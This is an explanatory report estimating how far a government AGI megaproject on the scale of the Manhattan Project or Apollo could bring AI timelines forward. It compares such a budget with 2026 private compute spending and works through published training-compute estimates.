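# How much a state-funded AGI megaproject could accelerate AI timelines

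## What would a state-funded AGI megaproject be?

A state-funded AGI megaproject would be a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Its advocates usually have in mind the American precedents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. A megaproject on that scale would spend between 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP in its peak year.

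Most of the difficulty is in estimating what would happen without the project. No American company was going to build an atomic bomb on its own in 1942, so nearly everything the Manhattan Project achieved counted as acceleration. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) are already spending very large sums to pursue AGI. If a government programme only bought the chips these companies would have bought and trained the models they would have trained, it would not bring AGI forward at all, despite its enormous size.

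Acceleration is measured against what would happen without the megaproject, so any estimate of it depends partly on what private companies will do. That changes quickly. A budget that would have been far larger than all private spending on AGI in 2020 would not be today.

### Timelines and compute

An AGI could do jobs as different as a tax lawyer's and a chip designer's about as well as the people who hold them. Even a very strong chess engine is not an AGI, because it can only play chess. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. For example, *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) reports that in surveys of the time, a large proportion of AI researchers expected AI that could outperform humans at many or all tasks within four or five decades, so by about 2060 or 2070.

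Developers train a model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers. Each operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It puts Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly nineteen times as much, and treats it as the largest training run up to July 2025.

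Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. About 6,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed could do the computation used to train GPT-4. The national project that Berg and Ho imagine would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s.

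Compute gets this much attention because money can buy it. Levin and Maas point out that, by contrast, hiring twice as many top researchers does not reliably produce twice as many theoretical advances.

### Three features, three levers

The term "AI Manhattan Project" has no official definition, but Berg and Ho proposed three features that capture most of what people mean by it: the US government starts the project; the project consolidates the private sector's AI resources, especially compute; and total investment in compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks.

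The definition's spending feature concerns total investment in compute, whoever pays. A government could satisfy it without appropriating much new money, by taking charge of what companies already planned to spend. This makes the definition a poor guide to how the project would accelerate AI timelines. It is more useful to distinguish the three levers a government would have: new money, pooling (putting compute now split among many owners and uses under one project), and legal priority over suppliers.

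Because the government would be in charge, the project would also have legal priority over other buyers. Berg and Ho don't list this as a feature, but they rely on it when they discuss electricity. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government require companies to fill its orders first. Berg and Ho imagine the project using the act to get generating equipment ahead of other customers and to requisition power from nearby plants. They point out that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project had a similar power, a priority grade called AAA.

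Pooling, legal priority and new money would affect a project's chip supply in different ways. Suppose five companies each own a million H100-equivalents, and the world's chip factories ship another million a year. Pooling gives one project five million chips at once without increasing the world's supply. Legal priority gives the project next year's million, leaving other buyers without them. New money helps only if it gets the factories to ship more than a million. Otherwise, the project and the companies bid against each other for the same chips, which raises prices and Nvidia's profits. Berg and Ho concede that their analysis leaves out such price effects.

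A megaproject that relied on pooling existing resources could have a large effect within months and then run out of resources to pool, whereas one that relied on new money might have no effect for years, until new factories and power plants opened. Estimates that give a single figure for "a Manhattan Project" (Berg and Ho's is about two years of extra progress in compute) combine the effects of different measures, so how much of the estimated gain would occur depends on which measures a government took.

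### When would a sprint work at all?

All of this assumes that a lack of resources is holding back AGI. Levin and Maas addressed that assumption in 2020, when they asked how anyone could tell that AGI was "a 'Manhattan Project' away".

Levin and Maas start with a thought experiment. In 1932, the US government could have devoted 40% of GDP to military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists had not yet broken the problem into parts that managers could assign to teams of engineers, such as isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses, but they had done so by 1942. In Levin and Maas's terms, a problem's "surface area" is how easily it divides into parts that people can work on simultaneously. The "runway" is the period when the surface area is large enough for a Manhattan-sized injection of resources to finish the job within several years. They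 loosely suggest that a sprint during this period would shorten a path of a decade or more to about three and a half years, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, as in Apollo.

Levin and Maas saw three possibilities. The field might still need basic discoveries before it reached the runway, which they thought most likely. It might already be on the runway without most people recognising it, if enlarging existing models would be enough. Or there might never be a runway, because AGI would come suddenly from one last theoretical breakthrough that costs almost nothing to implement. In that case a megaproject's budget would be close to useless, even if it could buy plenty of chips and power stations. Levin and Maas thought this improbable, since the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all came about through large-scale engineering.

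How would an outsider know which case holds? They proposed several signs to look for:

- researchers can list sub-problems that would add up to AGI if solved separately;
- they can estimate how performance grows with compute, data and training time;
- progress depends more on capital than on rare talent;
- several approaches can run in parallel, so that one failure does not stop the project;
- experiments return results quickly;
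- laboratories and governments behave as if they could put far more money to use.

In 2020, the evidence suggested that AGI was not within sprinting distance. No AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research and development. Levin and Maas reasoned that some of that money would have gone to AGI if anyone could have made a convincing case that it was this close. They also gave an example of a government that sprinted too early. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing roughly what people now call AGI with only a primitive idea of what it would require.

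The same test gives the opposite result a few years later. Berg and Ho estimate that by mid-2025, the hardware in the United States relevant to AI training was worth around $99 billion. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the field has reached a runway, or at least that people with a great deal to lose believe it has. Levin and Maas warned that investors and states can misjudge, and companies also buy chips to serve paying customers, which they would do whether or not AGI was near.

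However, the same evidence undermines the other part of Levin and Maas's 2020 account, which described a sprint as one or two orders of magnitude larger than any existing project and effectively beyond the private sector's means. Five years later, Berg and Ho found that extending the trend in Nvidia's AI sales to American companies gives roughly an Apollo-sized budget. The conditions that would make a megaproject effective had already attracted private money. A government that starts now joins a sprint already under way, so only what it adds to that sprint counts as acceleration.

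### From a thought experiment to a recommendation

Levin and Maas expected governments to change their minds abruptly, because a state that comes to believe it can sprint to AGI will infer that its rivals can too, and may start pre-emptively while still unsure that a sprint would work. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He pictured AI laboratories and cloud companies joined in a venture that the national-security agencies would in effect run. He thought the arrangement would be closer to defence contracting and would not need outright nationalisation.

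Five months later an official body asked for one. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, can only advise. The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted to approve, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Two specific measures come with it:

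- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with the funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.
- The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority grades under the Defense Production Act, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

The recommendation would provide new money and legal priority, but it would not pool resources. The contracts would go to leading companies, which could keep competing with one another and splitting the country's compute between them. The recommendation includes no budget, target date or estimate of the time it would save. The USCC also defines AGI unusually strictly, as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Many writers would call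 that superintelligence. A system could do most office jobs competently and still fall short of this definition, so the USCC's AGI would arrive later than AGI as defined here.

Critics questioned the proposal's reasoning. On the day of publication, the Obsolete Newsletter, which a freelance journalist writes on AI and geopolitics, said the call for a race rested on "threadbare evidence". People nevertheless kept discussing the proposal for a while, and two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, talked about it with Axios (2025) that February.

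The call for a Manhattan Project then lost its place at the top of the commission's recommendations. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains 28 recommendations, and the leading one was a new federal entity for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The big technology programme that year was for quantum computing and related fields, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). By November 2026 Schriver and Kuiken were chair and vice chair, and USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) gave a whole chapter to China's AI industry. Yet the summary of its 30 recommendations in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) mentions no AGI programme. A short news item could leave out a minor recommendation, but it would probably have included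 a second call for a Manhattan Project.

One of the 2026 proposals loosely resembles the DX rating. According to Radio Free Asia, the Commission wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not take up manufacturing capacity the United States needs, including advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging. This would favour American buyers over Chinese ones, but would not give any single American project priority over others.

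### What exists in late 2026

The Department of Energy had repeatedly made the Manhattan Project comparison by mid-2025, and President Trump made it again that November in his executive order launching the Genesis Mission. Under the mission, the department is linking the national laboratories' supercomputers and research data so that scientists can train models and AI agents for work in areas such as energy and materials. This pools some of the government's own computers, but it doesn't gather the frontier developers' chips into one project, and the goal is to apply AI to science rather than to build AGI.

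The Super Intelligence Force, for which Trump named a head in October 2026, coordinates policy and does not train models. Public ownership of AI companies is still only a proposal, and its effect on timelines is uncertain. A government that owned several frontier developers could pool their compute, but the money spent buying out shareholders would not buy more chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has recommended that the country "Build the American Alternative" to Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The committee is worried about a gap in cheap models that perform close to the frontier, which developers could fill without advancing the frontier.

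None of these has the three features that Berg and Ho listed. A classified programme is conceivable, but Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that a secret commitment of this size would at least have set off persistent rumours.

Congress seems unlikely to sponsor a race to AGI. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for investigations of AI companies, tighter chip export controls and broader reporting of safety incidents. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports some bipartisan support for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. It also counts more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed to restrict data centres. Congress could also slow the baseline, meaning AI progress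 without a megaproject. If local restrictions hold up private data centres and a federal project is exempt from them, that project would bring AGI forward by more than an identical one would have in 2025, but only because the baseline would be slower.

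## How does a Manhattan or Apollo budget compare with what companies already spend?

A megaproject that took the same share of the US economy in 2026 as Manhattan or Apollo did at its peak would cost about $130 billion to $265 billion that year. Technology companies will spend several times that on AI in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic each have yearly compute budgets well below $130 billion. The project's effect on timelines depends on how much of its budget would add to what would be spent anyway.

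### What the two programmes cost

The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts peak annual spending on both programmes at 0.4% of GDP. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion over five fiscal years ($22 billion in 2008 dollars), and Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen ($98 billion). In their peak years, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2%. Their GDP shares were the same because federal spending was a much larger part of the economy in the 1940s than during Apollo.

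The Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million from 1942 to 1944 but ended up costing roughly fifteen times that, so nobody had planned for it to reach 0.4% of GDP. Spending on both Manhattan and Apollo also fell quickly after the peak, so spending 0.4% of GDP every year for a decade would cost much more than either programme did.

The better figure for Apollo's peak is 0.4% of GDP, though some writers give 0.8%, which is a generous upper bound. The usual explanation for the higher figure is that it counts all of NASA, but this accounts for only part of the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, the peak year, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. If Apollo was 0.4% of GDP, all of NASA was about 0.6%. Reaching 0.8% would take around $6 billion, so anyone who uses that figure must also be measuring NASA's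 money differently, for instance by counting what the agency paid out during the year instead of what Congress granted it.

Even the upper bound is less than the US government has spent on research before. Total federal spending on research and development reached almost 2% of GDP in 1964, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies a US GDP of about $33 trillion. At that level, 0.4% of GDP is about $130 billion, 0.6% is $200 billion and 0.8% is $265 billion. Levin and Maas put the 0.4% share at about $80 billion a year in 2020. The extra $50 billion comes from inflation and economic growth, not from a more ambitious project.

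### What the industry spends

Most of the private total comes from the four largest hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on an enormous scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. After their first-quarter results, Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) put their planned 2026 capital expenditure (capex, spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings) at up to $725 billion. By the end of October, the companies' own forecasts totalled $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

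Those forecasts started the year at about $640 billion. In nine months, the companies raised their plans by $80–100 billion, most of a Manhattan-sized budget, without any government programme. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. A project at 0.4% of GDP would spend less in its peak year than the companies spent in that quarter.

Federal spending on AI for science is tiny by comparison. Agencies had committed just over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission's 278 projects by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That equals about two days of spending on property and equipment by the four companies and Oracle, which together spend about $2.5 billion a day, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

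Epoch AI estimated in May that AI capex by all companies would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. That equals about 3% of US GDP, though some of it is spent in other countries. A megaproject's annual budget would be between an eighth and roughly a quarter of that total.

However, much of this money does not go towards AGI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimates that about 75% of spending by the five biggest spenders goes directly to AI. Not all AI spending goes towards AGI, either. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI,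 Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A comparison with American GDP should also leave out spending abroad. Epoch AI treats about 70% of hyperscaler capex as American. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses a narrower measure, which counts American data-centre construction, networking equipment and computer purchases above their earlier trend. It puts AI-related investment at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, which was already the upper end of the megaproject range. The four companies' capex grew by more than half between the first quarter and the third. If the narrower measure grew at the same rate, it would now be about 1.25% of GDP.

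Of the four companies' $730 billion, 75% goes to AI, 70% of that stays in the United States, and at most half of the remainder goes to frontier developers, which leaves at most about $190 billion. This estimate is rough because it leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and smaller cloud companies, and applies a share of chips in use at the end of 2025 to spending in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry, so their share has probably risen. Still, the estimate suggests that a megaproject would be modest beside the four companies' total capital spending but about as large as the part that pays for frontier AI in the United States.

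### What one developer spends

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending was lower but rising faster. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, at least two thirds of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). By the third quarter, it was spending about $40 billion a year on compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the jump in costs pushed the company back to an operating loss on quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

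| Peak-year share of GDP | Budget | Compared with four companies' 2026 capex | Compared with OpenAI's 2026 compute bill | Compared with Anthropic's third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $130 billion | 18% | 2.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.6% | $200 billion | 27% | 4 times | 5 times |
| 0.8% | $265 billion | 36% | 5.3 times | 6.6 times |

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, may soon outspend the project. It expects to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and plans $278 billion in 2027 for its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. The 2027 figure exceeds even the 0.8% share. Plans on this scale can slip, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic, so the total is not xAI's research budget.

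### Buying compute and renting it

The table's last two columns overstate the megaproject's advantage, because they compare the cost of buying data centres with the cost of renting them. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's $40–50 billion a year goes on renting other companies' data centres for that year, while capex buys lasting assets. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking gear, which have useful lives of around six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and forty years.

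A Manhattan or Apollo budget can be compared with company spending by converting both into gigawatts of electrical capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion to build, according to The Information. Anthropic's financing implies a similar figure. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for slightly more than a gigawatt of chips, and data-centre developers borrowed about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the buildings.

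Renting compute costs much less in any one year than building it. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If its capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, it paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $50 billion would rent nearly four gigawatts for a year, while the same money would build one.

If the project spent its whole peak-year budget on construction, it could build between 2.6 and 5.3 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026. Even a peak-year budget of 0.8% of GDP would only pay for about as much capacity as one leading developer already rents.

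The project would have more computing capacity than the developer in later years, since it would still own those chips in the second and third years, while the developer would have to pay its rent again. Three years of spending at the upper figure would give the project about 16 gigawatts. If the government rented from the start instead, $265 billion would pay for about 20 gigawatts at OpenAI's 2025 price. No cloud company has nearly that much idle capacity, so most of it would have to come from existing customers. Converting the budget into FLOP requires further assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, which Berg and Ho made for their 2025 estimate.

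### If public money adds to private money

In the most favourable case, companies carry out all their plans and the government spends its $130–265 billion on top, raising total AI capex by about 13% to 26%. If all the extra money went to frontier work, spending there would rise by a far larger percentage, since frontier developers use less than half of the compute.

Epoch AI finds that capex at the four companies and Oracle has been growing by about 70% a year. At that pace, private spending rises by 13% in under three months and by 26% in a little over five, so a project that added that much would move the industry's spending forward by a few months. The gain in AI progress could be larger or smaller.

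A state megaproject would matter more if private spending stopped growing. Analysts' consensus forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If spending leveled off like this, an extra $265 billion a year from the state would add nearly a quarter to it, and companies would not reach the combined total on their own. But analysts have recently forecast too low. They raised their forecast for 2026 AI capex from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

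### If it replaces private money

Public spending crowds out private spending when companies cut their own plans in response, so total spending rises by less than the public budget. For example, if the government spends $200 billion and companies spend $150 billion less than they would have, the total rises by $50 billion, which is a quarter of the public budget and about 5% of AI capex in 2026.

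The Manhattan Project and Apollo hardly faced this problem, because the government was the customer for both. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with the federal energy programmes of the 1970s, whose technologies had to succeed with private buyers. AI in 2026 is closer to the energy programmes in this respect, though it already has private buyers.

A federal project could displace private spending in several ways. One is that companies might hold back because the government is doing the expensive part, but this seems unlikely while demand is so strong. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors its customers consistently want more compute than it can supply, so if a federal project rented one data centre, Anthropic would look for another. None of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed between May and July 2026 planned to cut their AI budgets.

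If the government outbids other buyers for scarce chips, private spending falls in real terms even if no company chooses to cut it. Epoch AI already reports tight supply in 2026 and a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting an AI chip, so some of the growth in capex pays for higher prices rather than more equipment. By the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which cover technical infrastructure and energy among other things. A new federal buyer would have to wait behind orders like these unless it used its legal power to put its own first.

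A state project could also displace private investment through the bond market. Federal borrowing hardly affected hyperscalers when they paid for everything out of profits, but they now borrow heavily. If the Treasury borrowed another $200 billion a year, it would compete with them for some of the same savings. The effect on interest rates would probably be small compared with that of existing federal borrowing, but it would tend to reduce private investment.

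Government chip purchases that only replace private ones could still bring AGI earlier if they move chips from advertising to AGI research. But that gain comes from pooling chips, which a government could do through orders or contracts without anything like $200 billion of new construction.

### If it guarantees purchases that lenders will not finance

The government could also promise to buy compute for years ahead, or to cover lenders' losses if a developer stops paying. The multiyear contracts that the USCC recommended in 2024 would partly do this, since a data-centre company can borrow against a federal contract. Such support would bring AGI forward only if private finance is running short.

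The hyperscalers can no longer pay for their plans from current income. Epoch AI compared their capex with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Capex was growing by 70% a year and cash flow by 23%, and in June Epoch projected that capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Capex has since overtaken it. According to PYMNTS, the four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft generated enough cash to cover its spending.

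The companies remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its life, and they have other sources of money. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, Finance.ua reports. Oracle intends to raise around $40 billion through debt and equity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

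But outside money, unlike profits, depends on investors' patience. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. In Bank of America's November survey, which PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending.

The best evidence that investors will keep lending is Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which studies how Anthropic funded its buildout. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year and it was unlikely to be able to pay for the plan itself. Investors supplied nearly all of the money as debt. For the chips, they lent to a separate company that owns the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more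 of these chips are deployed, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults.

Broadcom's backing is a private version of the guarantee that a government might offer. The $24 billion portion of the debt with that backing pays 5.75% interest, while a $4.5 billion portion without it pays 8.5%. Holders of the unbacked debt are also repaid after the others, so the 2.75-point difference overstates what the backing alone is worth. The backing therefore saves at most $660 million a year on the $24 billion, which is useful to Anthropic but hardly decisive. Some investors lent without any backing, so a federal guarantee for the same deal in early 2026 would have lowered the cost of a data centre that was going to be built anyway.

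Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from the cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. These companies are smaller than Google and borrow on worse terms, so both claims could be accurate for different borrowers. Epoch's argument is stronger for frontier developers because it is based on loans that investors made.

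It also dates from August, before the autumn results. The arrangement relies on a few rich suppliers being willing to back everyone else, including Google, which backs the rent on the data centres for Anthropic's chips. Free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) at Google's parent, Alphabet, was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Meanwhile, spending commitments are getting much larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue ran at an annual rate of about $68 billion. If that revenue stopped growing, lenders would have good reason to refuse the next round of financing.

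At that point a federal guarantee could support a lot of construction with a small budget. If the government backed $500 billion of loans and borrowers defaulted on a tenth of that amount, with nothing recovered, the government would lose $50 billion, well under half of a Manhattan-sized budget. Nearly all of the construction would count as acceleration, since no one else would have paid for it.

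A government guarantee is risky because lenders may have a good reason to refuse. During the energy crisis, Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry considered too uncertain. The programme ended in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen and the fuel was no longer worth making. An AI guarantee would fail similarly if developers' revenue never covered their lease payments, although the government would still have the chips.

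The timing of a megaproject therefore matters as much as its size. While investors are still lending, public money mostly competes with private money for the same equipment. If the four companies instead cut their capital spending by a fifth, or about $146 billion a year, a Manhattan-sized programme would replace most of that money. AGI would then arrive sooner than without the programme, though perhaps no sooner than people expected before the cut.

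## How were the published estimates of the acceleration reached?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho concluded that an American megaproject could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than would otherwise be expected. They estimated the compute separately from a budget and from Nvidia's sales, and the results roughly agree. The two-year gain is less certain because it depends on how fast private training runs would have grown anyway. At the growth rate Epoch AI now reports, the gain is closer to one year.

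### From a budget to a training run

The budget calculation starts with $244 billion a year, which was 0.8% of US GDP in 2025, and assumes that the project spends this much for three years running. It then multiplies seven numbers:

| Factor | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | Apollo's share of GDP, on the higher of the two usual figures |
| Hardware share | 0.8 | The remaining fifth pays for everything other than hardware |
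| Three years of purchases | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | A dollar buys 30% more computing power each year |
| Computing power per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | An H100 working with 16-bit numbers |
| Length of the run | 8.64 million seconds | 100 days |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | Chips achieve 40% of their peak speed |
| Lower precision | 2 | Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers |

The product is 1.18 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Berg and Ho round to 1.2 × 10²⁹. They describe this as about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but it is about 5,700 times. A multiple of 10,000 fits their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

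Multiplying only the first four factors gives the project's computing power, equivalent to about 17 million H100s. All of the project's chips, including those bought in the first year, would have to work on one training run. To finish by the end of 2027, the run would have to start by late September, with the final year's purchases already installed.

The assumed budget is high, since 0.4% of GDP is a more accurate figure for Apollo's peak spending. Three years of spending at that share would pay for a training run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

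### From Nvidia's sales to a training run

The second calculation starts with the chips that American companies already own or will buy. To value the existing stock, Berg and Ho multiply Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023 and 2024 by the American share of the world's AI compute in each year, then write the chips off evenly over four years. That gives $99 billion. Extending the revenue trend adds about $230 billion a year on average. They convert the total into 27 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 12 million were in use worldwide at the end of 2025, if chips take two quarters to install.

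The conversion from dollars to chips is hard to reproduce exactly. At the prices in the budget calculation, the same money buys between 18 and 23 million H100-equivalents, depending on whether the $230 billion includes costs other than hardware. Part of the gap is probably because spending rises over the period, so more of the money buys later and better chips. The total would be higher if the calculation included Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

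Berg and Ho say that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That seems too high. An H100's standard specification is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. If the run uses 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, as in the budget calculation, the sum is:

27 million × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP

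Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require about 160 days or 65% utilisation. The correction doesn't change the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, since 1.8 × 10²⁹ rounds to it. Berg and Ho don't explain how they chose that figure, but it also lies between their two published results.

The two calculations agree because a budget of 0.8% of GDP was about what American companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware. Companies would have bought the 27 million chips anyway, so in this calculation the project's whole advantage comes from using them together. Berg and Ho attribute about a year of the gain to consolidation alone.

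### Converting compute into years

Suppose the leading company's largest training run grows by the same factor every year. If the project's run is 16 times as large as the company's at the same date, and private runs grow fourfold each year, the company needs two years to catch up, because 4 × 4 = 16. In general, the company catches up when its yearly growth factor, raised to the power of the number of years, equals the compute multiplier. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

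years gained = ln(compute multiplier) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The compute multiplier is the project's compute divided by what the leading developer would have had at the same date, rather than by today's record. The headline run is 500 times the size of Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, but it would take place at the end of 2027, almost three years later. With growth of 4x a year, private runs would be about 53 times the size of Grok 3 by then, or 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The compute multiplier is therefore 500 / 53, or 9.4, and the acceleration is ln(9.4) / ln(4), or 1.6 years.

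With growth of 5x a year, the private run at the end of 2027 would be 4.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The multiplier falls to 4.9 and the gain to one year. The same method gives a gain for each of the other estimates:

| Project's training run by the end of 2027 | Where the figure comes from | Years gained at 4x growth | Years gained at 5x growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Budget of 0.4% of GDP | 0.7 | 0.2 |
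| 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Budget of 0.8% of GDP | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Nvidia's sales, corrected | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Berg and Ho's headline | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Nvidia's sales, as published | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, mistakes in counting chips have a limited effect on the estimated acceleration. Doubling the project's compute adds only six months to it if private runs grow 4x a year. The largest published compute figure is two and a half times the smallest, but the resulting accelerations differ by only eight months in the 4x column. Changing the growth rate from 4x to 5x makes about as much difference.

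Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling used a growth rate of about 4x a year for training compute. Its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, gave 4x to 5x a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI reports about 5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At 6x, the headline run would be only seven months early.

There is also a case for a lower rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which used Epoch's data to break compute growth into spending, chip prices and the length of training runs. Together these give 3.6x a year, and at that rate the headline run is almost exactly two years early. The published gain is therefore possible, but only if compute grows more slowly than the bottom of Epoch's current interval.

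Berg and Ho don't show how they converted compute into years. They may have measured from GPT-4 rather than Grok 3. If training compute grew 4x a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in October 2029, 1.8 years after the end of 2027. That is close to their answer, but this calculation doesn't account for how far Grok 3 already was above that trend.

### Why "the end of the decade" sounds further away

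Berg and Ho also compare their result with Epoch's 2024 study, which they say examined whether growth of 4x a year could continue until a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP "by the end of the decade". They say a national project could reach that scale by the end of 2027, which is three years earlier if "the end of the decade" means December 2030.

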